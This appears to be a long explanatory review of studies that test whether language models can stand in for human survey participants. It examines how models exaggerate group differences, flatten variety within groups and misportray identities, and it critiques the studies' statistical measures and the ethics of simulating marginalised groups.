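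If GPT-3.5 rated every paragraph half a point higher than its writer would, the models would seem to inflate difficulty by half a point even if they wrote exactly what insiders write. There is some reason to expect an error in this direction. A woman who describes two insults may rate her paragraph 2 because she knows that the rest of her week was fine, but a reader knows only about the insults. GPT-3.5 may also overrate a mild paragraph about "systemic barriers" because its wording resembles the example for 5.

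Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the examples could bias the ratings, but argue that the error should be in the same direction throughout because they used the same method for every response. That is a good defence of comparisons among the models, but not of comparisons between models and people, because GPT-3.5 didn't rate the people's answers.

People also rated their own answers to the political questions, from conservative to liberal, while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers. Wizard Vicuna's answers scored as too liberal for every group, but those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored close to insiders' answers. Using different raters therefore does not always create a large gap. This is only a partial check, because GPT-3.5 could be well calibrated on politics but badly calibrated on hardship.

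More recent research on models as raters is less reassuring. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, collected 1,198 posts from six Reddit forums, for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. Insiders, outsiders and models rated each writer's distress as none, mild, or moderate or worse. The table shows how often each rater rated distress higher or lower than the insiders' combined rating.

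| Rater | Too much distress | Too little distress |
|---|---|---|
| Human outsiders, combined | 18% | 19% |
| Olmo 3 | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral 3 | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% |

The outsiders' errors were balanced between overestimates and underestimates, while most of the models overestimated distress. The problem was worst on posts where insiders saw little or no distress. The three open models were right on only 31–44% of these, and GPT-5 and Gemini also overestimated distress on them, but Claude Opus 4 did not. The researchers deliberately picked many emotional posts, which makes the models' errors look more frequent than they would be on ordinary posts. On a random sample, however, the errors of the open models and Gemini were still mostly overestimates.

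GPT-3.5 was not among the models tested. If it has the same weakness, it would overrate mild paragraphs more than bleak ones. If GPT-4's paragraphs about White people were milder, that alone could make GPT-4 appear to inflate difficulty more for White people than for Black people.

Testing the rater on all groups together would not rule this out. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), four models passed a test of whether they could stand in for human raters of chatbot safety. When the researchers required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed, all on Latino raters.

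The obvious remedy is to have GPT-3.5 rate the human paragraphs too, or to have people rate all the paragraphs without knowing who wrote them. Other researchers can't do this with the original data because Wang and colleagues published only the models' answers. The participants' answers are sensitive, and the consent form did not allow their release.

Until someone runs that check, the finding that outsiders overstate difficulty is on firmer ground than the finding that models overstate it more.

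### Differences from one identity to another

Wang and colleagues also found that all four models exaggerated the differences between identities. The models' answers changed more with the identity than people's did, even when those people were outsiders imitating the group. The effect was much weaker for the toxic messages and the complaints, where answers varied little anyway.

Some of the models' imitations of different people were crude. When asked how to reply to a friend who was moving to a new planet, GPT-4 began with "Hey girl!" or "Hey sis" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man. Llama 2 opened most of its replies as a Black woman with "Oh, girl". Researchers sometimes use identity prompts on such questions just to get a wider range of ideas. Wang and colleagues object that this treats identity as a fixed set of differences, and they found that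 other prompts, such as invented hobbies and habits, gave at least as wide a range.

This result is based on two tests. One checks whether two paragraphs about different identities differ more in meaning than two about the same identity. The other, a chi-square test, checks whether two sets of ratings are likely to come from the same distribution. Both give stronger results when answers within each group are alike, so they do not measure the size of a gap in the everyday sense.

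For example, suppose 100 paragraphs for one identity all score 4 and 100 for another all score 5. The chi-square statistic is 200. Now suppose people's ratings, also 100 per group, are spread evenly over the scores 1 to 4 for one group and 2 to 5 for the other. The averages are still one point apart, but the statistic is only 50. Like the variance share, these tests can therefore give a larger value either because the group averages are further apart or because scores vary less within each group.

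The models wrote uniform answers, which probably explains part of the exaggeration. Uniformity can't easily explain greetings like "Hey sis", though, because their content differs between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) finds the same mixture of uniformity and exaggerated group differences in newer models, whose answers depend far more on political views or country than real people's answers do.

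### Whose answers the models resemble

To test for misportrayal, Wang and colleagues removed phrases such as "as a woman" so that these could not cause the result. They then measured in six ways how much a model's paragraphs differed from those of insiders and outsiders.

Two of the measures compare wording. The team split each paragraph into single words and pairs of neighbouring words, then calculated the Jaccard distance, the share of these items that appear in only one of the two paragraphs being compared. "Life is hard" and "Life is good" contain seven different items and share three, so their distance is 4/7, or 0.57. Another two measures compare meaning, using embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT designed for whole sentences. For both wording and meaning, the team calculated the average distance over all pairs of model and human paragraphs, and the distance from each model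 paragraph to the nearest human one.

The last two measures use the ratings from 1 to 5. One is the difference between the average ratings. The other, the Wasserstein distance, is how many points the ratings would have to move, on average, for the two distributions to match. If a model always gives a 3 while half the insiders give a 1 and half give a 5, the averages are equal but the Wasserstein distance is 2.

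Average distance over all pairs and distance to the nearest neighbour can also give different results. Suppose a model always scores 4, outsiders always score 4.5, and insiders are split equally between 2 and 4. The model is closer to the outsiders on average (0.5 points away, compared with 1 for insiders), but its nearest neighbours are the half of the insiders who also score 4.

With four models and six measures, each identity has 24 comparisons for the question about life in America. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in

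- 23 of 24 for a White person
- 18 of 24 for a person with impaired vision
- 16 of 24 for a non-binary person.

If the models were equally close to both groups, fewer than one comparison in 24 would come out this way by chance. The results also do not depend on GPT-3.5's ratings, which only eight of the 24 comparisons use. Even if all eight favoured outsiders, so did at least 15 of the 16 text-based comparisons for a White person, ten for a person with impaired vision and eight for a non-binary person.

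The pattern was weaker for women and White men, according to the short workshop version of *Large Language Models Cannot Replace Human Participants*. On the political questions, it appeared again for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. It also appeared for women and Generation Z, but less for White people. One model's answer on immigration, written as someone with impaired vision, expressed regret at being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". There was no misportrayal on the toxic messages or the complaints, where the models gave much the same answer whichever identity they were given.

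Wang and colleagues suspect that writers who mention a group are often outsiders. For example, medical professionals, not autistic people, wrote most of the early texts about autism. This could also explain the surprising result for White people. Because writers often leave out the word "White", a model answering as "a White person" may rely on texts about race, many of them by people who aren't White.

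### How much the misportrayal counts show

A count of 23 out of 24 shows that the models were consistently closer to outsiders, but it doesn't measure how much closer. In many cases, insiders and outsiders did not differ significantly. The differences were clearer for Black people and Black women, but neither was among the three identities with the highest counts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if insiders and outsiders write nearly the same thing, it hardly matters which of them a model resembles more.

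The average distances have a further problem, which is that they depend on how varied each group's answers are. If all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine distance between a model's paragraphs and a group's paragraphs is

$$\text{average distance} = 1 - \bar{\mathbf{m}} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{h}}$$

where **m̄** is the average of the model's embeddings and **h̄** the average of the group's. When people write very different things, their embeddings point in different directions and partly cancel out, so **h̄** is shorter and the distance is larger. Suppose all the averages point the same way, with a length of 0.8 for the model, 0.7 for outsiders and 0.6 for insiders. The model is then 0.44 from the outsiders and 0.52 from the insiders, although it has the right average content for both. If outsiders draw on the same stereotype and insiders on different lives, this measure can find misportrayal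 where there is only a difference in variety.

Some participants probably used a chatbot to write their answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 human answers and judged that 32 of the 800 came from a language model:

| Identity | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Millennial | 7 | 4 |
| Man | 5 | 0 |
| Woman | 0 | 8 |
| Non-binary person | 2 | 6 |

The team found no reliable way to detect these answers, so it did not remove them. Six out of 100 would barely change an average, but they could have a large effect on the nearest-neighbour measures, since a single paragraph by ChatGPT might be the closest match for many of GPT-3.5's. Chatbot answers tend to resemble one another. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), survey answers written by language models had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 with one another, compared with 0.35 for people's. For women and non-binary people,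 the outsiders included more suspected chatbot users than the insiders did, which would make misportrayal look more common than it is. For Millennials and men, the insiders included more, which would have the opposite effect.

The groups of outsiders also differed in composition. Of the 100 who wrote as a Black person, 84 were White, while the 100 who wrote as a White person included 48 Black and 28 Asian people. Comparing outsiders' errors about the two groups therefore also means comparing different judges. On the combined axis, an outsider could share half of the identity, and 47 of those who wrote as a White man were White, presumably most of them women. Insiders and outsiders also sometimes differed in age. Among those who wrote as a Black woman, 61 insiders but only 30 outsiders were 45 or older, so some of the difference between their answers may reflect age.

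The label "impaired vision" poses a separate problem because the prompt gave blindness, low vision and colour blindness as examples. Outsiders' and models' answers may well have described blindness, the most striking of these, while many of the insiders had something milder. Those answers would then be wrong about the people in the study, but not necessarily about blind people.

### Uniform answers

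The evidence for flattening is more consistent. Wang and colleagues compared the variety of each model's 100 answers with that of the 100 insiders' answers, using four measures: how many of the words and word pairs in an answer are rare in the other answers, the average distance in meaning between two answers, the total variance of the embeddings, and how many of the five ratings appear at least once. On every question, all four models gave less varied answers than insiders for nearly every identity and measure.

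Two of the four measures, the average distance in meaning and the total variance, always give the same ranking if all embeddings have the same length, so they count as one. The agreement between wording, meaning and ratings is still good evidence.

The models' answers about being non-binary left out some of the variety in the insiders' answers. The models repeatedly described the difficulty of having other people ignore one's pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they". Some insiders also wrote about pronouns, but in different ways. One explained, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns." Another wrote about misconceptions over who counts as non-binary.

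GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave especially uniform answers, and their 100 answers typically covered only three of the five ratings. The rating method might have contributed, since GPT-3.5, which rated the answers, was given examples of a 1, a 3 and a 5 but not of a 2 or a 4. The method can't fully explain the uniformity, because the same rater's scores varied more for the other two models. Chatbot use among the human group members would, if anything, have made their answers look more uniform and so hidden some of the models' flattening of the groups.

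The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the 100 insiders differed in age, income, region and much else, whereas each model got the same one-line description 100 times. Giving a model 100 different profiles might produce more varied answers. The test is still relevant to anyone who uses a short identity prompt. Increasing the models' randomness did not make their answers as varied as the insiders' answers.

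The team didn't compare the variety in the models' answers with the variety in outsiders' answers. Research on outgroup homogeneity suggests that outsiders' imitations might also be too uniform. If so, the models could be understating the variety within groups no more than people do. The study suggests that models do worse than human outsiders on difficulty, but on uniformity it shows only that they do worse than members.

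### Imitating a member or estimating an average

An outsider writing as a Black man may describe more hardship than he believes is typical, because he has only four or five sentences to show that he is speaking as a Black man, and racism is an obvious subject. The study contains no outsiders' estimates of how hard Black men find their lives on average, so it is unclear how much of the outsiders' error reflects their beliefs and how much comes from the writing task. The same uncertainty applies to the models' error.

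*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead asked people and models to read 120 online comments and estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each one toxic. It compared these estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. The GPT models were more accurate than individual human judges, including those who belonged to the group. People underestimated how many members would find the comments toxic. The models came closer, and some guessed slightly too high.

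One estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average answer of three to five actual members. Averaging so few answers gives a noisy estimate, so matching its accuracy is less remarkable than it sounds. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, using one woman's answer as the estimate gives either 0% or 100%, which is wrong by 60 or 40 points. A model's estimate of 70% is wrong by only 10 points, even without information about any particular woman. In the study of 16 identities, each average comes from 100 people, so most of this noise cancels out.

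The two studies are consistent with each other. Both found that models do well at judging toxic messages, and Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal on that task. Describing a whole life in the first person gives a model many more chances to make mistakes. The most direct way to separate beliefs from storytelling would be to have insiders, outsiders and models estimate a racial group's average difficulty rating, but nobody has done this yet.

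### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the full study with models from 2025 or 2026. Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would make the same errors as long as developers train them the same way, but this prediction appears to be untested for the difficulty ratings.

Aquilina and colleagues come closest, because they compared insiders, outsiders and recent models on the same scale. Several models overstated distress more than outsiders did, as the older study would suggest. But the models were rating real people's posts, not inventing members' lives. The outsiders also didn't know which forum a post came from, so stereotypes about the group had less chance to affect their ratings. When the researchers told the open models which community had written a post and asked them to adopt its perspective, the models gave lower distress ratings. On posts from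 the women's forum, the share of ratings that were too low rose from 8% to 17%. Telling a model about someone's identity therefore doesn't always make it overstate that person's troubles.

Stereotypes of some groups are cheerful, so a model can also make life in a group look too pleasant. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), one participant who tried a simulated person with Down syndrome complained that "everything is just so pleasant and nobody would say this". The participant thought this cheerfulness was a stereotype because it denied people with Down syndrome a full range of emotions. This was one person's reaction to one persona.

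In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), five newer models described themselves as members of various groups, and their descriptions varied least for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas. The models' simulated answers were furthest from real ones for White personas and closest for Black personas. This fits the older finding that models portray White people especially inaccurately, although the task was different.

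### Speaking for others

Wang and colleagues think misportrayal is wrong for reasons besides inaccuracy. They draw on the philosophers Linda Alcoff and Gayatri Spivak, who wrote about what happens when people with more power speak for people with less. The audience may stop listening to the group itself, and outsiders' accounts of its life can replace the members' own. This can reinforce the hierarchy that excluded the members. For example, a company that asks a model what it is like to be blind doesn't need to find and pay blind people to answer.

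Wang and colleagues consider this most serious for the question about life in America. A person's identity may influence their views on healthcare, but it is the basis of their standing to say what life as a member of the group is like. A model that writes "as a Black woman, I feel" has not had the experience it describes. They are more tolerant of using models to label toxic messages when human labelers would be too expensive, or to try out a study before recruiting anyone.

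Part of this argument would still hold if models became perfectly accurate, because replacing non-binary respondents with a flawless imitation would still leave non-binary people out of the research. Wang and colleagues quote the legal scholar Katrina Geddes, who warns that when predictions are easy to produce, letting people decide for themselves "will feel increasingly costly".

Wang and colleagues' historical argument is less secure where it relies on misportrayal. The argument is about marginalised groups, but the highest count was for White people. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision fit it better. Outsiders have a long history of speaking about Black people, but the models did not consistently sound more like outsiders than insiders when answering as Black people. The flattening result supports the argument better because it held for nearly every group, and Wang and colleagues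 point out that a one-dimensional portrayal does more damage to groups that others have long portrayed that way.

Amin and colleagues also note a practical objection: recruiting members of every small group is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible. If the alternative is to ignore a group, a rough simulation could draw attention to problems that researchers would otherwise miss. Alcoff herself did not conclude that people should never speak for others, since silence can also leave the less powerful worse off. But Amin and colleagues agree that people are still necessary when their participation matters in its own right.

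It may help to present a model's answer as an estimate, such as "about 70% of women would probably object to this comment." Readers can see that this is a guess and can check it by asking women, whereas they may not think to check a first-person paragraph because it looks like testimony.

Other researchers make a similar argument using the term epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as sources of knowledge. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* compared 193 people with five open models on stereotypes about 50 groups, each defined by a combination of identities, and found systematic differences. Models can also replace what people say about themselves. In *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), some models that replied to people in distress swapped the reason a person had given for one associated with that person's group, so that "financial worries" became "your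 immigration status".

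## Predicting what groups see in abstract images

A model that predicts Republicans' views on gun control may only be repeating claims about them from its training text, and a person who follows the news may be doing much the same. To study what people and models do when they have little to repeat, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) examined predictions of what different groups see in inkblots and abstract art. Hardly anyone has written about whether Republicans and Democrats see different things in inkblots, so someone who predicts a difference has to infer it from a general idea of the two groups or make it up.

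The researchers used four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art. They looked for images that were aesthetically neutral and had no explicit symbols but were complex enough to suggest many things. The inkblots are better documented than the art, because psychologists have used the same ten for a century and have published what people usually see in them. In norms compiled by the psychologist Zygmunt Piotrowski, for example, 94% of people saw a four-legged animal in the pink part of one card. A model may have learned these common answers, but they would not help it tell Republicans' answers from Democrats'.

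For the first-order answers, 300 people each looked at four of the images. For each image, they wrote down three objects, three abstract concepts and one feeling that it brought to mind. They reported which groups they belonged to only at the end, so the questions about identity could not influence what they saw. The researchers then divided the same answers in five ways:

- men and women
- Republicans and Democrats
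- introverts and extroverts
- city people and country people
- morning people and night people.

For the second-order answers, they recruited another 300 people for each pair of groups and asked them to predict what members of each group would write. Many of these judges must have belonged to one of the two groups. Their predictions therefore mix insiders' and outsiders' views, so the experiment does not measure outgroup homogeneity.

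Two small models that can process images, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B Vision, did both tasks. In the first-order task, they received a short identity prompt such as "You are a Republican". In the second-order task, they received the same instructions as the human participants, with no identity. The researchers ran each prompt 80 times per image.

### Entropy and separability

The researchers measured the variety of a group's words by their entropy. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers that consist of word *i*, then

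$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when everybody gives the same word, and it rises as answers spread over more words. Suppose 100 people each name one object. The entropy is 2 bits if four words come up 25 times each, but about 0.85 bits if one word comes up 85 times and three others come up five times each.

People's words had high entropy, a measure of variety, and the models' words had much lower entropy. Part of this difference comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The researchers varied it between 0.3 and 1. At 0.3 a model mostly repeats its most likely answer, so including these runs lowers the entropy. The number of answers also affects entropy, because a larger sample contains more rare words.

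The other measure is separability, which is how often a classifier can tell from the words alone which of two groups they belong to. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers used language models as the classifiers. With GPT-4o mini in this role, the results for Republicans and Democrats were:

| Source of the words | First-order answers | Second-order answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49.3% | 65.0% |
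| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 90.4% |

The classifier could not distinguish what Republicans saw in the images from what Democrats saw. It was somewhat better at distinguishing people's predictions for the two parties, and it rarely misclassified GPT-4o mini's predictions.

These percentages are easier to interpret as overlap. Let *o* be the overlap between two groups' answers, which is 1 if the groups give every answer equally often and 0 if they have no answers in common. For groups of equal size, the best possible classifier scores

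$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{o}{2}$$

A real classifier can do no better than this. So, leaving chance aside, a score of 65.0% means that people's predictions for the two parties overlapped by at most 70%, and a score of 90.4% means that GPT-4o mini's predictions overlapped by at most 19%. A score near 50% could mean either that the groups overlap completely or that the classifier missed a difference.

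A language model is therefore a questionable choice of classifier. If it relies on its own beliefs about Republicans, it will miss real differences that don't fit them. It may also do especially well on words that GPT-4o mini wrote, since the same beliefs produced them. A second comparison, which used no classifier, gives some reassurance about the first problem. The researchers measured how similar pairs of people's answers were in wording and meaning, and found that answers from two people in the same group were hardly more alike than answers from two people in different groups.

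Two groups are also easier to tell apart when each uses only a few words, provided those words differ between the groups. GPT-4o mini's first-order answers were uniform yet almost impossible to separate, because it wrote much the same words as a Republican and as a Democrat. The identity prompt changed its answers very little in this task, whereas in the study of 16 identities the models' answers changed too much with the identity. The questions in that study were about politics or life as a member of the group, so the identity was obviously relevant. It has no obvious relevance to an inkblot unless the instructions ask for a contrast between two groups.

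City and country people are a useful comparison with the parties because people feel much less hostility about where others live. To compare meanings, the researchers turned each set of seven words into an embedding with Sentence-BERT and plotted the embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most. Llama's predictions mostly stayed closer to its first-order answers than GPT-4o mini's did to its own. But Llama's predictions for city and country people moved a long way in both directions and formed different clusters. Models can therefore produce sharp contrasts without a political conflict to draw on.

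On the same map, people's answers formed one continuous cloud for every pair of groups. GPT-4o mini's answers often fell into several tight clusters with little between them, and Llama's were more clustered than people's but less than GPT-4o mini's. Some of these clusters may correspond to images for which the model had a stock answer, so they are weaker evidence of stereotyping than they appear.

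### Exaggerated or invented differences

Zhao and colleagues conclude that people and models make different kinds of mistake. They argue that people somewhat exaggerate weak but real tendencies in what groups see, while still expecting varied answers. The models' stereotypes match neither the models' own first-order answers nor real differences between groups, a mismatch the researchers call "stereotype hallucination".

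Suppose 12% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats see an eagle in an image. A judge who predicts 30% and 10% has exaggerated a real difference, but one who predicts that Republicans will see a flag, when almost nobody in either party does, has invented a difference. Exaggerated differences are in the same direction as the real ones but larger, while invented differences have no consistent relation to the real ones.

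The figures for the two parties don't fit this account of people very well. At 49.3%, the classifier found no difference between the parties, yet people predicted a moderate one. By this measure, they seem to have invented a difference rather than exaggerated one. Representativeness, the idea that people overweight the traits that best distinguish a group, doesn't explain this either. If Republicans and Democrats name a word equally often, its ratio is 1, so there is no difference to exaggerate.

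The main evidence for exaggeration is that people's predictions stayed fairly close on the map to what people actually saw, while the models' predictions often did not. This shows that people have a realistic idea of what an inkblot looks like to others, but not that they know how groups differ. If a judge predicts "butterfly, wings, eagle" for Republicans and "butterfly, wings, rainbow" for Democrats, both predictions will be close to real answers, but the predicted difference between the parties may not exist.

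The parties may differ in ways that the experiment was too small to detect. Three hundred people who each saw four of 12 images make about 100 people per image, or at most about 50 per party if the parties are equally represented. If 10% of each party would name a certain word, two samples of 50 will typically differ by about six percentage points by chance. The experiment therefore could not reliably detect a difference as small as the four points in the eagle example. To tell whether people exaggerate real differences or invent them, researchers would need far more first-order answers, and would have to check word by word whether the predicted differences go in the same direction as the real ones.

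People can invent group differences in what others see in inkblots. In the 1960s, when psychiatrists still classified homosexuality as a disorder, many clinicians believed that gay men were more likely to see certain things in Rorschach cards, such as women's clothing. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *Illusory Correlation*, describe how Loren and Jean Chapman (1969) tested where this belief came from. They showed students Rorschach answers paired with statements about the people who had supposedly given them, with no correlation between the two. The students still reported the same links as the clinicians. They reported a strong link even in a version where the Chapmans never paired these answers with homosexuality.

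The Chapmans' students saw a stereotyped difference even though the evidence in front of them contradicted it, so the judges in the newer experiment, who had no evidence, could presumably imagine one too. Knowing more about a test did not protect people from this error. Watts and colleagues also describe a 1976 experiment in which students looked for links between ten kinds of behaviour and the scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. None of the behaviours was linked to one scale more than another, but undergraduates reported links for six of them, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported links for nine.

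The evidence therefore supports a difference in degree between people and models better than a difference in kind. GPT-4o mini's predictions separated the parties much more sharply than people's did and were less varied. The claim that the models invented differences is well supported, but nobody has shown that the differences people predicted correspond to real ones, so the claim that people only exaggerated is not.

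### Giving the model a person's earlier answers

The researchers anticipated the objection that a one-line identity prompt gives a model no way to imitate a particular individual. To address it, they gave GPT-4o mini the images and each person's real words for three of the four, then asked it to predict that person's words for the fourth. They left out age, party and all other background information so that the model could not rely on group stereotypes.

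The predictions were more varied than the answers from identity prompts, as measured by entropy, but still much less varied than people's answers. For all five pairs of groups, two predictions for members of the same group were also more alike, in both wording and meaning, than two real members' answers.

Predictions for people in different groups were almost as similar as predictions for people in the same group. This matches the real answers, in which group made little difference, but the match is unimpressive because the model wasn't told which group anyone belonged to. It could have applied a stereotype only by guessing people's group from their words.

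Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining uniformity to the models' architecture and argue that better prompts cannot remove it. Results from one small model and one kind of prompt are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The model also had only 21 words to learn from, and what someone sees in three inkblots may reveal little about what they will see in a fourth.

Even a perfect forecaster's best guesses would be too uniform in that case. If the best possible predictions of a numerical answer have a correlation of *r* with the real answers, then

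$$\text{standard deviation of predictions} = r \times \text{standard deviation of real answers}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, the best guesses would vary only a fifth as much as the answers. Unlike a forecaster, a simulated respondent should give a plausible answer with all the quirks of a real one, even though this makes it a less accurate prediction for that individual.

A much larger test with ordinary survey questions had similar results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used language models, mostly GPT-4.1, to build digital twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. They gave 1,784 of these people and their twins 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes in total. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was about 0.20, compared with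 0.15 for twins based on only 14 background facts such as age, income and party.

With all outcomes rescaled from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed by an average of 0.13 from those of the twins with only background facts, and by 0.25 from the real people's. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the full twins relied heavily on stereotypes. Some closeness is unavoidable because both sets of twins had the same 14 background facts, but giving the full twins hundreds of further answers changed their responses surprisingly little.

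The team also tried the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 still gave the best results overall. Zhao and colleagues, meanwhile, found that models produced false group differences even after further training on the participants' own answers.

### A false statement to the judges

Before making their predictions, the second-order participants read that "we have found statistically significant variations in associations" between the two groups. The researchers included this false statement to see how people imagine a difference once they expect one. The 65.0% figure therefore does not measure how different people think the parties are when nobody has suggested a difference.

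An earlier experiment gives some idea of how much a false statement like this can affect people's judgements. In *Imagined otherness fuels blatant dehumanization of outgroups*, Van Loon, Goldberg and Srivastava (2024) showed 398 Democrats and Republicans a fake chart of how people had answered a word-association task about America. The first version placed the other party's answers far from those of typical respondents, and the second mixed the two together. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how abnormal the other party's view of America was. Their ratings rose by 0.20 points after the first chart and fell by 0.05 after the second, a small effect (*d* = 0.29).

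That is only partly reassuring. One chart may not do much to change partisans' firm opinions about how the other side sees America, but a statement from researchers about what Democrats see in an inkblot could have more influence, because few people already have an opinion about that.

Van Loon and colleagues also ran a study of 771 partisans without giving them any false information. Participants picked the words they thought the other party would associate with America, and the words they thought most people would. On average, only 60% of the words they picked for the other party were also ones they picked for most people, compared with the 50% expected from random picks. People therefore imagine differences on a politically loaded subject even without false information, but this may not apply to abstract art.

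The models and people got the same second-order instructions, so the false statement alone does not make the comparison unfair, but it may have affected them differently. A person can doubt or forget the claim, while a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as an instruction to produce a contrast. This could partly explain GPT-4o mini's jump from 50.5% to 90.4%. Repeating the second-order task without the statement would show how much of the jump the statement explains.

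### One model against hundreds of people

The human predictions came from hundreds of people with different ideas about each group, while GPT-4o mini's came from one model answering the same prompt repeatedly. Separability therefore depends on how consistent the predictions for each group are, as well as how large a difference each person or model predicts between the groups.

The classifier would be right 65% of the time, as it was in the experiment, if everyone agreed that Republicans and Democrats see slightly different things. It would also be right 65% of the time if everyone believed that the parties see completely different things, but 65% of people had one view of which party sees what and 35% had the opposite view. If one person with a strong stereotype answered 80 times, that person's predictions might be as easy to separate as GPT-4o mini's.

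Giving the model people's earlier answers does not solve this problem, because the researchers did so only for first-order answers. A fairer test would ask each person to make many predictions and measure how sharply that person separates the groups. Another would simulate many different judges and pool their predictions.

The lack of disagreement among a model's answers is a serious flaw for anyone using the model in place of a survey, whatever the cause. A company that asks GPT-4o mini 80 times how men and women will react to a new logo gets nearly the same opinion 80 times. But this doesn't show that the model's opinion is more stereotyped than an average person's.

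Both models were small and are now old, and the researchers call for tests of larger ones. A larger model might predict similar answers across parties, since their supporters have little reason to see different things in an inkblot, but research on a different task suggests that size alone may not help. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, proposed that people can come to see differences between identical groups because of how they explore their options. For example, a manager who hires one good cook from a group may keep hiring from it and never find out that people from other groups cook just as well.

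In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models by having them assign tasks to members of made-up groups that did not differ. The models came to favour different groups for different tasks. The researchers report that the assignments were less fair than people's and that the problem was worse in newer and larger models. These models formed their biases over a series of decisions, whereas GPT-4o mini and Llama had no experience of how the groups had responded to the images. A larger model could therefore assign tasks unfairly and still make more cautious predictions about inkblots.

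## Group differences in simulated opinion surveys

Opinion surveys are a better test of models than inkblots, because thousands of real people have answered the same questions and their answers often do differ by group. Three studies from 2026 ran this test, and their findings seem to conflict. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, July) found that models greatly overestimate how well identity predicts people's opinions. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, August) found that giving a model a completely different identity barely moved its answers toward those of the new group. Wang, Shan and Ku (November) found that models mostly make groups look more alike than they are.

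| | Chen and colleagues | Robbani | Wang, Shan and Ku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | General Social Survey (US), World Values Survey (63 countries) | 15 rounds of Pew's American panel | One round of Pew's panel, International Social Survey Programme (US respondents) |
| Models | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral 7B | 11 open models, plus GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 |
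| Information about each person | Five to seven traits, including politics in the US survey | Two traits | 15 traits, not including politics, and eight earlier answers |
| Form of the answer | One answer, or written-out probabilities | Probability of each answer letter | Probability of each answer |
| Main measure | Share of variation that the group explains | Movement toward the new group's real answers | Gap between two groups in percentage points |

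### Politics as a guide to everything

Chen and colleagues took 10 questions from recent rounds of the General Social Survey (GSS), with 14,704 respondents, and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS), with 91,774. For each question, they drew about 100 of these people and described each one to a model with a short list of traits. The GSS list included party and political views. The WVS list contained only age, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. In one version of the prompt, they asked the model for the single answer the person would give, and in another they asked for the probability of each possible answer.

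The study's main measure is the variance share, here the share of variation in answers that political views explain. It compares the model with real people by subtracting one share from the other. One GSS question asks whether it is better for everyone if the man works and the woman looks after the home. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's answers, but 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for the models. Between 13% and 24% of real people in each of the seven political categories have a great deal of confidence in banks, so knowing someone's politics tells you very little about whether they trust banks.

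These are extreme cases. Across all combinations of trait and question with ordered answers, the median excess on the GSS was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. On the WVS it was between 3 and 14 points, leaving out one model that mostly failed to produce valid probabilities. The measure requires answers with a natural order, which only three of the ten GSS questions have, those on gender roles, banks and happiness.

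Some of this median excess may be an artefact of the sample size. Even if answers had nothing to do with politics, the averages of seven political categories would differ a little by luck. With *k* groups and *n* respondents, these accidental differences on average explain

$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

of the variation, which is about 6% for seven groups and 100 people. The real people's shares come from the full surveys, where this effect is negligible, but the models' shares come from about 100 simulated respondents per question. The team got its confidence intervals by resampling the same respondents, which does not remove the bias. An excess of a few points is therefore weak evidence of exaggeration, while an excess of 50 or 60 points is far too large to be luck. The researchers also report Cramér's V, a measure of association that needs no natural order and so covers all ten questions. It gives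 the same overall picture, but small samples inflate it too.

If politics determines too many answers, it also makes those answers correlate with one another. Suppose two opinions are each linearly related to politics, in the same direction, and nothing else connects them. If politics explains 10% of the variation in each, they correlate at 0.10. If it explains 64%, they correlate at 0.64, and a person's view on gun permits is enough to make a good guess about their view on abortion.

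Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found this tightness in simulated respondents. They compared 28 models with the 2024 GSS on 52 questions about attitudes. Political scientists call the degree to which opinions hang together "constraint". One way to measure it is to find the single scale that best summarises all the answers, known as the first principal component, and calculate how much of the variation it captures. If every pair of the 52 items correlates at *r*, this share is

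$$\frac{1 + 51r}{52}$$

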